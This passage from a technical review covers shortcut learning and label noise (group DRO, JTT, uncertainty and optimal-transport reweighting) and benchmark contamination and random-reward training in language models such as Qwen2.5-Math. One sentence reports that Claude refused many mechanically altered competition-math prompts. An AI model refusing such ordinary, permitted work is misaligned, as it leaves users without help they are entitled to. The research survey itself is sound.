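Fine-tuning large models on examples where shortcuts fail can help. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two image-and-text models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on misleading images and tested them on kinds of spurious correlation absent from those images. As the training images covered more kinds, accuracy on the unseen kinds rose, but accuracy on ordinary images fell. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three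 methods of fine-tuning language models on data where 10% or 90% of examples contained a spurious pattern. Performance was often, but not always, lower at 90% than at 10%, and no method was best on every task.

### Group DRO with strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues obtained their largest improvements by combining regularization with a different training objective. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. The developer labels the group of every training example, such as "cow on sand", and training repeats three steps:

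1. Take examples from a group and calculate their loss.
2. Raise that group's weight by an amount that grows with the loss, then rescale the weights of all groups so that they add up to 1.
3. Update the network, multiplying the effect of each example by its group's weight.

On its own, group DRO often changes little. If a network can memorize every example, the loss is close to zero in every group, and the solution is nearly optimal for both group DRO and ERM. Strong weight decay or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every example. In the cow-and-camel set, a network that gets all the exceptions wrong has an average error of only 5%, so ERM penalizes it little. Group DRO penalizes it heavily because the exceptions form groups of their own, which makes the worst-group error 100%.

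| Dataset | Training | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, group DRO | Average, ERM | Average, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds | Strong weight decay | 21.3% | 84.6% | 95.7% | 96.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| CelebA | Strong weight decay | 37.8% | 86.7% | 95.8% | 93.5% |
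| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% | 94.6% | 91.8% |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 81.4% |

Sagawa and colleagues reported an overall improvement in worst-group accuracy of 10 to 40 percentage points. Without extra regularization, group DRO helped somewhat on Waterbirds but not on CelebA. Only early stopping helped BERT on MultiNLI; stronger weight decay did not.

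Regularization also reduces the gap between training and test accuracy, though less for small groups. On Waterbirds with strong weight decay, the gap was still 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant the developer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training puts more weight on the small group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

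A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. With the weight penalty and stopping point tuned for each method, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it reached 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%, because groups sampled equally often can still differ in how hard they are to fit.

Most of group DRO's advantage seems to come from the last layer. In Izmailov and colleagues' Waterbirds experiments, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% and group DRO with early stopping had 90.6%. After DFR, which retrains only the last layer, ERM had 91.1% and group DRO had 90.0%. The ERM network had already learned to represent the birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background.

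### When a remedy can work

On CelebA, group DRO alone left worst-group accuracy at 41.1%, and strong weight decay alone lowered it to 37.8%, but together they raised it to 86.7%. A remedy therefore has to make the exceptions hard to memorize while the training objective still requires the model to get them right. Using the core feature is then the easiest way to get them right, provided that the feature is reliable enough and the model can learn it.

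Other successful methods also meet this condition. DFR trains only one layer, which has limited capacity to memorize, on data with as many exceptions as ordinary examples. The adjusted loss of Behnia and colleagues requires much higher scores on exceptions, which makes them harder to memorize even for a model that fits every label. Margin control limits how far a model can enlarge its scores, without needing group labels.

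Weight decay also made a large difference in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025), which tests methods that use masks to mark the parts of an input a model should ignore. For four of the methods, worst-group accuracy depended on the strength of weight decay but hardly on how many training examples had masks. Another method worked equally well at every strength, as long as some masks were available.

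Group DRO can only protect groups that the developer has identified. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that, however the data are divided into groups, there is at least one group whose omission means that either ERM is an equally good solution for the remaining groups, or group DRO has a solution that is worse than ERM for the omitted group. A developer who labels backgrounds but not lighting could therefore get a model that does worse than ERM on cows photographed at night.

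Choosing the penalty strength or stopping point also requires enough held-out examples where the shortcut fails. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports unstable results for group DRO on some datasets and attributes them to validation sets with only two examples from each minority group.

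## Whether exceptions can be told from wrong labels

Methods for repairing shortcuts and methods for cleaning noisy labels both look for training examples with a high loss. Noise cleaning treats a high loss as a sign of a wrong label, so it discards the example or reduces its weight. Shortcut repair treats it as a sign of an exception to the shortcut and increases the weight. If a dataset contains both exceptions and wrong labels, noise cleaning can discard the exceptions, and shortcut repair can give more weight to the wrong labels.

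### Just Train Twice

The standard example of shortcut repair is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Evan Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021. It needs group labels only in a validation set, and it has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary model, stopping before it has memorized the exceptions.
2. Collect the training examples that this model gets wrong, called the error set.
3. Add many extra copies of the error set to the training data, and train a second model on the result.

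If every label in the cow-and-camel set is correct and the first model has learned the background rule, the error set consists of the 50 exceptions. Counting each of them 19 times balances the full set, as reweighting does. JTT also works well on benchmarks with clean labels. *Improving Group Robustness under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6%, compared with 68.7% for ordinary training.

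### The 140 photographs with a high loss

Now suppose someone flips 10% of the labels at random, so that 95 ordinary photographs and 5 exceptions have wrong labels. The background rule disagrees with the recorded label on 140 photographs, of which 95 are mislabelled ordinary photographs and 45 are correctly labelled exceptions. It agrees with the recorded label on the 5 mislabelled exceptions, because it predicts "camel" for a cow on sand, and that is the label the cow now has.

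The background now matches the recorded label in 86% of photographs, so a model that uses only the background does best if it is 86% confident. On each of the 140 photographs where the two don't match, it gives the recorded label a probability of 14%, for a loss of about 1.97. Because the loss is the same on all 140, no threshold on it can separate the 95 from the 45.

The next table compares ways of treating the 140 photographs. For each treatment, it gives the share of the resulting training set on which each rule matches the recorded label, counting repeated photographs each time they appear. The reversed background rule predicts "camel" for grass and "cow" for sand.

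| Treatment of the 140 photographs | Animal rule | Background rule | Reversed background rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 90.0% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| Count each one 19 times | 48.6% | 24.4% | 75.6% |
| Discard them all | 99.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Discard the 95 and count the 45 exceptions 19 times | 99.7% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

Upweighting all 140 by any factor above 9 makes the reversed background rule fit the labels best of the three rules, and a model that learned it would get every ordinary photograph wrong. Discarding all 140 removes every correctly labelled exception. The background rule then fits the remaining 860 photographs perfectly, while the animal rule does not match the labels of the 5 mislabelled exceptions.

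### Benchmarks with added noise

Oh and colleagues tested JTT on Waterbirds after flipping labels at random. Its worst-group accuracy fell to 56.5% with 10% of labels flipped and to 2.7% with 30% flipped. With ordinary training it fell only to 62.9% at 30%, so JTT made the result worse. JTT's average accuracy at 30% was 10.7%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the second model must have learned mostly reversed labels, as in the calculation above.

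JTT can still outperform ordinary training when some labels are wrong. Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, tested it on coloured MNIST digits with 1% exceptions and 10% noise. On test images where colour no longer indicated the digit, JTT scored 63.2% and ordinary training 39.2%. The result may differ from Waterbirds because MNIST has more categories. With ten digits, the wrong labels are spread over many answers, so upweighting them does not teach the model one consistent reversed rule.

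Ahn and Yun also ran several noise-cleaning methods on data with a shortcut. Nearly all removed almost every wrong label, but they also removed many exceptions. The researchers then gave the exceptions 50 times the usual weight during training, which a developer could do only if they knew which examples were exceptions. With this weighting, the model fitted the exceptions easily, and the cleaning methods could remove the noise but keep the exceptions.

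Generalized cross-entropy (GCE), the loss that resists wrong labels but can also strengthen a shortcut, lowered accuracy from 39.2% to 19.5% in the same coloured-digit test. With 5% exceptions and 50% noise, however, it did about as well as ordinary training.

### Using the model's uncertainty

One alternative is to ignore the recorded label and measure how certain the model is, usually with entropy. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer. With two categories, it reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the model gives each a probability of 50%.

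Suppose a model relies mainly on the background but has learned something about the animals. Grass adds 2 points to its score for "cow" and sand subtracts 2, while a cow adds 1 point and a camel subtracts 1. Photographs of cows then get these results:

| Photograph | Recorded label | Probability of recorded label | Loss | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Cow | 95% | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Cow on grass | Camel | 5% | 3.05 | 0.19 |
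| Cow on sand | Cow | 27% | 1.31 | 0.58 |
| Cow on sand | Camel | 73% | 0.31 | 0.58 |

The mislabelled ordinary photograph has the highest loss, but the entropy is high for both cows on sand and low for both cows on grass. Selecting the 50 photographs with the highest entropy would therefore find all the exceptions. Five of the 50 would have wrong labels, the same 10% as in the whole dataset. By contrast, 68% of the 140 photographs that the background rule gets wrong have wrong labels.

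Oh and colleagues prove a similar result for a linear model with many features. Wrong labels are no more common among the examples on which the model is most uncertain than in the whole dataset, but they are more common among examples with a high loss.

This signal works only if the model has learned part of the core feature. A model that used only the background would be equally certain about all 1,000 photographs, so its entropy could not distinguish exceptions from wrong labels. The signal is also unreliable if the model has memorized the wrong labels, because its uncertainty may reflect the memorized examples.

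Oh and colleagues design their first network to address these problems. They train it with mean absolute error, which is equivalent to GCE with q = 1, to discourage it from memorizing wrong labels. That loss can make the network too confident about exceptions, so they add a penalty for confident predictions and average the answers of several versions saved during training. They then train a second network in the ordinary way on data that repeats the most uncertain examples.

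The method still worked well when some labels were wrong. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 82.8% with the original labels to 81.8% with 30% of labels flipped, and on CelebA it fell from 82.6% to 77.8%. Its selection was far from perfect, since exceptions made up at most 30% of the Waterbirds examples it selected, though they are only 5% of the dataset.

Randomly flipped labels are artificial noise, so Oh and colleagues also used naturally noisy measurements of how strongly drugs bind to proteins. On one such dataset, repeating the examples with the highest loss raised the worst group's squared error from 0.86 to 1.20. Repeating the most uncertain examples lowered it to 0.79, but this improvement is smaller than the variation between runs.

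Ahn and Yun combine entropy with noise cleaning. Their first network trains mainly on examples with a low loss, so it learns the shortcut from correctly labelled ordinary examples. They then sample training examples in proportion to their entropy and train the final network with GCE. By then, exceptions are common enough in the training batches that GCE is less likely to treat them as noise. The method reached 91.8% accuracy in the coloured-digit test with 1% exceptions and 10% noise. On photographs of human actions, it gained 8 points over ordinary training, but it gained less than 1 point on a version of CIFAR-10 with visual distortions as the shortcut.

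### Weighting by a clean reference set

Jo and colleagues get their extra information from a validation set with clean labels and known groups. Their method gives each training photograph a weight in five steps:

1. Choose a reference set from the validation photographs. For randomly flipped labels, it contains equal numbers of ordinary photographs and exceptions in each category.
2. Convert all the photographs into lists of numbers with a network pretrained on other images, so that similar photographs get similar lists.
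3. Treat each training photograph as a pile of gravel and each reference photograph as a hole. Separately for each recorded label, find the cheapest way to move all the gravel into the holes, where the cost of a move is the amount of gravel times the squared distance. This is an optimal transport problem.
4. Calculate how much the total cost would change if each pile were slightly larger. The result is high for a photograph that is unlike the reference photographs or has too many similar photographs competing for the same holes.
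5. Give more weight to photographs with lower results, and train a single model with these weights.

A photograph of a cow on grass mislabeled "camel" can be matched only to reference photographs of camels. Some of those camels also stand on grass, but if the pretrained network represents the animals well, the cow is still far from all of them and gets a low weight. An ordinary photograph of a camel on sand has similar reference photographs but competes with hundreds of others for them. A photograph of a camel on grass has a close match and little competition, so its weight is high.

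When Jo and colleagues removed the competition by replacing the transport calculation with the distance to the nearest reference photographs, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with the original labels fell from 90.9% to 76.7%.

They also compared their method with others after randomly flipping training labels. The table combines their Waterbirds results with those of Oh and colleagues, who used a different set-up, so small differences between the two papers' results mean little.

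| Method | Reported by | Worst group, original labels | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Oh and colleagues | 68.7% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 62.9% |
| JTT | Oh and colleagues | 84.6% | 56.5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| Uncertainty | Oh and colleagues | 82.8% | 84.2% | 83.2% | 81.8% |
| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Neighbour-based correction | Jo and colleagues | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
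| Optimal transport | Jo and colleagues | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

Group DRO loses nearly 40 points even though it uses group labels for the whole training set. Wrong labels raise a group's loss and therefore the weight Group DRO gives it. They may also put examples in the wrong groups. If a developer defines groups by recorded label and background, flipping 30% of labels moves about 1,049 landbirds into the group "waterbird on land". That group keeps only about 39 of its 56 real members.

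The transport method's advantage was smaller on other datasets. At 30% noise on CelebA, it reached 78.2%, compared with 70.2% for neighbour-based correction and 54.8% for group DRO. On CivilComments, it did no better than two of the three other methods. Jo and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty in that dataset is the shortage of toxic comments, which can be addressed simply by balancing the two categories.

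With correct training labels, a reference set of about 60 photographs was enough for a worst-group accuracy of 89.8% on Waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of the reference labels instead, accuracy fell but was still 82.5%, even though about 60% of the reference photographs labeled "waterbird" then showed landbirds. The method still needs examples of every important group, and Jo and colleagues leave open what to do when the validation set lacks one.

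### Wrong labels concentrated in small groups

The neighbour-based method in the table first corrects each label by a vote among the most similar training examples, then retrains the last layer. When mistakes are scattered at random, most of an example's neighbours have correct labels and can outvote a wrong one. The vote does not work if the mistakes fall mainly on the exceptions.

Jo and colleagues tested this by flipping labels only among the landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. The worst-group accuracy of neighbour-based correction fell from 88.1% with 10% of those labels flipped to 7.5% with 60% flipped. The 60% case involves only about 144 wrong labels, or 3% of the training set, far fewer than in the earlier test with 30% noise. But the closest matches of a typical waterbird on land are then mostly mislabelled waterbirds, so the vote gives it the wrong label too.

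Once more than half of the exceptions have wrong labels, most training labels in those groups match the background rule, so the true labels have to come from another source. The transport method uses a clean reference set, and it still reached 78.3% with 60% of the labels flipped. Jo and colleagues built the reference set for this test from exceptions alone, but used a balanced one for random noise. A developer would often not know which kind of noise to expect, and therefore which reference set to build.

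### Separate scores for the animal and the background

Fazla and Hashemi measure how hard each example is for two networks, using its average loss over each network's training. They train the first network to rely on the spurious feature by giving more weight to the examples it already fits well. They then train the second to learn the core feature by adding the first network's predictions to its output scores, as in memorization-aware training.

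In principle, these scores could separate the 140 photographs. A cow on sand labelled "cow" should be hard for the background network but easy for the animal network, while a cow on grass labelled "camel" should be hard for both. The scores might also identify the 5 mislabelled exceptions, which should be easy for the background network and hard for the animal network. This assumes the animal network learns to recognize the animals without memorizing many of the wrong labels.

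Fazla and Hashemi instead use the scores to select a small training set. Their method first randomly picks examples that are hard for the spurious network, and uses the second score only to choose among the rest. A model trained on a tenth of the Waterbirds training set reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% for ordinary training with balanced categories on all the data.

Their main experiments add no wrong labels, and the selection rule would probably have trouble with them. If the rule had to choose 100 photographs from the noisy cow-and-camel set, it could take all of them from the 140, and about 68 would have wrong labels. Also using the second score at that step might prevent this.

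### Sensitivity to blurring

In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, Kumar (2026) waits until a model has fitted its training set, when the loss is low on both ordinary examples and exceptions. The method then blurs every training image and flags those whose predicted label changes. The idea is that a memorized label depends on fine details, which blurring destroys, while a broad pattern such as the background survives.

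On Waterbirds, this method flagged about 70% of the exceptions, but only 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Because ordinary photographs are much more common, only 169 of the 462 flagged photographs were exceptions. Rebalancing the training set with these flags raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while rebalancing with the true groups raised it to 85.8%. Kumar added no wrong labels, used only one dataset, and trained only once for each result.

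The method would probably confuse exceptions with wrong labels, because a network has to memorize both. After blurring, the prediction for a cow on sand might change from "cow" to "camel", and for a mislabelled cow on grass from "camel" to "cow", because the model relies on the background in both cases. The leave-one-out score has the same limitation. Kumar argues that flagging ordinary photographs by mistake does little harm, since they only get extra weight, but this would not be true if many of them had wrong labels.

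### What the loss leaves out

When a model disagrees with a recorded label, a developer needs evidence about the true category that does not come from the spurious feature or from that label to tell which is wrong. A model that has partly learned the core feature can provide some of this evidence, and so can a pretrained network combined with a few clean examples.

A person can also provide it by looking at the photographs. Someone who rechecked the 140 photographs with a high loss would correct 95 labels and identify 45 exceptions. Only the labels of the 5 mislabelled exceptions would still be wrong. The developer could then safely give the 45 exceptions more weight. This is practical for a small dataset of familiar animals, but much less so for a million medical scans that only specialists can read.

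### How wrong labels can strengthen a shortcut

Wrong labels may also make a model more likely to learn a shortcut. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, prove this for a linear classifier that can memorize its whole training set. As in the earlier theory, training favours the solution with the smallest weights, and memorizing each example makes the weights larger.

With correct labels, the animal rule leaves nothing to memorize in the cow-and-camel set, and the background rule leaves 50 photographs. When 10% of labels are wrong, the figures are 100 and 140. At 30%, they are 300 and 320. The animal rule's advantage therefore shrinks from 50 photographs to 40 and then to 20. In general, it is

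n × (1 − γ) × (1 − 2η)

where n is the number of examples, γ is the share that follow the shortcut and η is the share of wrong labels. If the core feature requires larger weights than the spurious one, this advantage has to make up the difference, and noise makes that less likely. More data increases the advantage.

Qiao and Low saw the effect in a simulation with 1,000 examples, 99% of which followed the shortcut. With no wrong labels, the classifier was almost perfect on new exceptions. As the researchers added wrong labels, its errors on exceptions rose steadily, and much faster than its errors on ordinary examples.

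Evidence from real images is weaker. When Oh and colleagues flipped 30% of labels, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 5.8 points and its average accuracy by 7.6. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy hardly changed, while average accuracy fell by more than 9 points. If noise had greatly increased reliance on the shortcut, worst-group accuracy should have fallen more than average accuracy. But these models already relied heavily on the shortcut, so the effect had less room to appear.

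Noise did more damage when Qiao and Low used group labels to balance the groups in ordinary training. On Waterbirds, flipping 10% of labels then lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 61.4%. Two methods designed to ignore spurious features were less affected by noise on coloured digits, but did no better than ordinary training in this test. Qiao and Low suspect that shortcuts are a milder problem in real datasets, partly because the spurious feature is not always the easier one to learn. In CelebA, for example, a person's gender may be harder to recognize than blond hair.

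### How spurious features can lead to wrong labels

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022), in *Spuriosity Rankings*, sorted the images in 357 ImageNet categories by how strongly they showed spurious features, such as water in pictures of otters. Models usually did worse when these features were absent, but in 15.7% of the categories they did worse when the features were present.

One such category is "car wheel", where accuracy was 54.2% lower on the images that most strongly showed the spurious feature, the body of a car. Car bodies appear with wheels, but they are also the core feature of several car categories. Many of these images show a whole car, so "car wheel" is at best an incomplete label.

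Wang and colleagues checked this with a later set of ImageNet labels that records every object in an image. In the five categories where the spurious feature lowered accuracy most, 80% of the images that showed the feature most strongly contained objects from more than one category, compared with 8% of the images that showed it least. They think that objects appearing together probably caused the labelling problems, but the comparison shows only a correlation.

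This kind of noise depends on what else is in the picture, unlike the random flips in most of the experiments. A hurried annotator who sees sand and writes "camel" would mislabel cows on sand but not cows on grass, which is the concentrated noise that made neighbour-based correction fail. A model that uses the background rule predicts these wrong labels, so their loss is low. Finding them would require rechecking some of the photographs that the model fits easily, as well as those with a high loss.

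## When a memorized detail works as a shortcut

The shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA appear in thousands of training examples. A network can also learn a misleading cue from only two or three examples, and then it is hard to tell whether the network has memorized something or learned a shortcut. Language models raise the same problem when they reach a good benchmark score by recalling published answers.

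### Cues that appear in a few images

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, describe an earlier case in which a training set contained a photograph of Tony Blair against a pink background. The trained classifier gave "Tony Blair" a higher probability for any image with a pink background.

To find out how few examples this takes, they marked some of the training images in one category of a standard dataset, such as the zeros in MNIST. The mark was either a small shape in a corner or a fixed pattern of random noise over the whole image. After training, they added the same mark to test images and counted how often it raised the probability of the marked category by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest noise pattern, three marked images among 50,000 or more were enough for a significant increase on all three datasets.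 In some cases a single image was enough.

Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, however many training images carried the mark. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 87.6% and 89.3%. But when Yang and colleagues put the mark on test images from other categories, accuracy began to fall more steeply once around 10 to 100 training images carried the mark.

The effect also occurs with natural cues, though less reliably. Yang and colleagues used photographs labelled by both object and setting. They removed every training photograph with one setting, such as autumn, and then put back ten that all showed the same object. In five of nine trials, the network then mistook significantly more of the other objects in that setting for the one in the ten photographs, which made up less than 0.02% of the training set.

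Weight decay and random input noise both reduced the networks' reliance on rare cues, but neither removed it completely. Weight decay works better against rare cues than against common shortcuts because a rare cue, like a memorized photograph, helps with too few examples to offset the penalty on large weights.

### How a model stores an irrelevant background

A cue can leave a trace even if it appears only once and has nothing to do with the label. Bombari and Mondelli (2024), in *How Spurious Features Are Memorized*, analyse this for linear regression on a fixed set of features, with enough features to fit every training label. Each input has a core part, which determines the label, and an irrelevant part, such as a background of random noise. They ask how adding one training example changes the model's output on some other input, and prove that

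change on the other input = alignment × change on the training example

Alignment measures how similar the two inputs are in the model's features, after removing what the other training examples already determine. Because the model fits every label, adding the training example changes the model's prediction on it by its label minus the prediction the model would have made without it.

Suppose that cows are labeled +1 and camels −1, and that one photograph of a cow has an unusual fence in the background. The fence alone, with the cow removed, has an alignment of 0.3 with the full photograph. If a model trained only on the other photographs would give this one a score of 0.8, training on it as well raises the fence's score by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. If the model would have given it −0.5, the fence's score rises by 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45. The background's score therefore changes most when the model can't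 predict the photograph's label from the others, which suggests that exceptions to a shortcut will change the scores of their backgrounds more than ordinary photographs will.

Averaged over examples, the covariance between the label and the model's output on the background alone is at most

alignment × √(squared error on new data) × standard deviation of the label

A model that generalizes better therefore memorizes less of this kind of detail. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the alignment settles near a positive constant for two theoretical models of neural networks. They also tested ordinary networks by surrounding each training picture with its own frame of noise and later showing the networks only the frame. The results on MNIST and CIFAR-10 matched the theory's predictions.

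### Memorization by origin, shortcut by effect

A rare cue counts as memorized because the network's use of it comes from a few identifiable examples. The usual leave-one-out score would not detect this. A network would recognize a marked zero as a zero without having trained on it, so that image's score is close to 0. The marked training images affect predictions on other inputs, such as a marked seven. Measuring that effect requires training networks with and without the marked images and comparing their predictions on those other inputs. Feldman and Zhang used this kind of comparison to estimate a training image's influence on a test image.

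The same cue works as a shortcut. The rule "a marked image is a zero" is correct on the training set but fails on a marked seven, which a rule based on shape would classify correctly. An i.i.d. held-out set won't reveal this failure. If three of the 60,000 training images have the mark, a held-out set of 10,000 has only about a 39% chance of containing any marked images, and those will also be zeros.

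The Tony Blair case is less clear, because other people are presumably also photographed against a pink background. If so, the link between pink and one name was an accident of the sample, and using it is overfitting in the strict sense. A large enough i.i.d. held-out set would reveal the overfitting, although errors on such a rare background would barely change average accuracy.

### Reading most text once

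A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, developers usually have so much text that the model goes through most of it about once. Most passages are therefore new to the model when it predicts them, so the training loss is close to the loss on unseen text and there is little overfitting in the ordinary sense. Overfitting can return in later stages, when developers train repeatedly on smaller datasets.

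The average loss does not show what happens to repeated passages. If hundreds of websites copy a competition problem and its solution, the model trains on that passage hundreds of times and can memorize it, even though the passage is a tiny part of the training text. Shortcuts also persist, because new text from the same sources contains the same misleading patterns. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a small network that learned its shortcut from examples that never repeated.

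### Three explanations for a falling score

Suppose that a model solves 80% of the problems in a published benchmark but only 50% after someone alters them. The model may have stored the published answers. It may have learned templates, meaning solution methods that it applies when the wording looks familiar. Or it may have a real but narrow skill that doesn't extend to the altered problems. The following tests help to separate these explanations:

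| Explanation | Completes a question from its first part | Different names and numbers | Different wording, same mathematics | Fresh questions of equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Yes | Score falls | Score falls | Score falls |
| Surface templates | No | Score holds | Score falls | Score holds where the wording is familiar |
| Narrow skill | No | Score holds | Score holds | Score holds for the kinds of question practised |

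The tests are imperfect because altering a problem can also make it harder, and because one model may fit several rows at once. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) makes a related distinction between leaked test questions and heavy practice on one type of question. It notes that a model that has seen 10,000 school word problems may need much less reasoning for the next one than a model that has seen three.

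In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for stored answers in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model trained for mathematics. They gave it only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model and benchmark | Reproduced the rest of the question exactly | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
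| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The contrast with LiveMathBench, which came out after the model, is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training text contained many of the MATH-500 problems.

The same model also shows signs of relying on templates. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that it still solved common benchmark problems when they changed the numbers, which stored answers can't explain. It often wrote Python code as part of its reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. It stopped writing code when they retold the problems with a different story, possibly because the habit was tied to familiar wording.

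Other open models have memorized benchmark text. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports signs of MATH problems in the training data of four small models. Their contamination scores ranged from 26.3% for Gemma-2-2B to 70.8% for Falcon3-3B-Instruct, compared with about 14.8% for an older reference model. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the signs disappeared when the researchers redefined the arithmetic operators but kept the rest of the wording.

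Leading models' scores drop less on fresh questions. *EternalMath* (2026), which takes research-level problems from recent papers, found only a negligible drop on those published after the models' training data ended. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), five leading models' proofs passed at about the same rate on 88 university-level problems with solutions online as on 126 without, a difference of 1.1 percentage points. The models may not have trained on every online solution, which could make the comparison less sensitive. Even so, these results make it unlikely that stored answers are the main reason for the models' scores on these problems.

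The evidence from changed formatting is more mixed. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical changes to the text of problems from AIME, an American school competition. Most leading models performed well, though Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Some of the changes disrupted how a model splits text into pieces, so the losses don't necessarily come from memorization or templates. Automatic detection of leaked questions may not settle such cases either, because existing methods often give conflicting results, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes.

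### Random rewards that improved a model

A puzzling result with Qwen2.5 has made these distinctions matter more. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to each question, and a program gives 1 point for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes answers that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

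Wrong rewards resemble label noise. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, describe the usefulness of a noisy checker by

J = 1 − P(reward for a wrong answer) − P(no reward for a right answer)

A perfect checker has J = 1. A coin toss has J = 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, so its rewards contain no information about which answers are right. A checker that flips 40% of rewards at random has J = 0.2, which in theory slows learning to a fifth of its usual rate. In one study, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when 40% of questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards.

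Shao and colleagues found that training with rewards assigned by coin toss raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched deliberately wrong labels raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models usually gained little or got worse under the same false rewards. On AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than any of the models' training data, false and weak rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

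### The contamination explanation

Wu and colleagues argue that the model had already memorized the answers to MATH-500 and that training made it more likely to recall them. They tested this by training the same model on newly generated arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Rewarding correct answers improved its performance steadily. Random rewards gave unstable results with no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made its performance collapse.

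They also suggest how random rewards could favour memorized answers. The usual training method limits how much one round of updates can change the probability of each piece of text, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value.

1. Random rewards push a probability up as often as down, so within these limits the pushes cancel on average.
2. Beyond the upper limit, the method ignores further upward pushes, and only downward ones remain. Below the lower limit, only upward ones remain.
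3. A piece of text with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach. It can still fall below its lower limit of 0.68, where training pushes it back up.
4. The net effect is upward. At a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and the model can cross either one.

Training would therefore strengthen whatever the model was already almost certain to write, including memorized solutions.

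The arithmetic test is good evidence that random rewards don't teach mathematics in general. It is weaker evidence for stored answers, because the new problems also differ from MATH-500 in type and scoring. They are long calculations with decimal answers, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for close results. A habit that helps with competition problems might be useless for long calculations.

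Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for the recall inside the network by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with false rewards. On MATH-500, the trained model assigned higher probability to the correct answers but lower probability to the full text, including the questions. For Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell.

They then focused on questions the model got wrong before this training and right afterwards, which they treated as leaked. Copying internal signals from the trained model into the original one suggested that recall begins in layers 18 to 20. When they restored part of those layers to its earlier state, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

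In another test, a detector applied to layer 19 flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had changed from wrong to right. Damping 50 neurons while the model answered the flagged questions made 19 of the answers wrong again. The detector flagged none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions or the 30 AIME 2025 questions.

These results suggest that some of the gain depends on recall, since the changes mainly affected older benchmarks. But 109 of the 128 new correct answers remained correct after the damping. The definition of "leaked" is also too broad, because a question can go from wrong to right when a model learns the expected answer format. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as leaked, although Wu and colleagues found that the model could complete only 0.37% of its questions when given the first 60% of each.

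### Rival explanations

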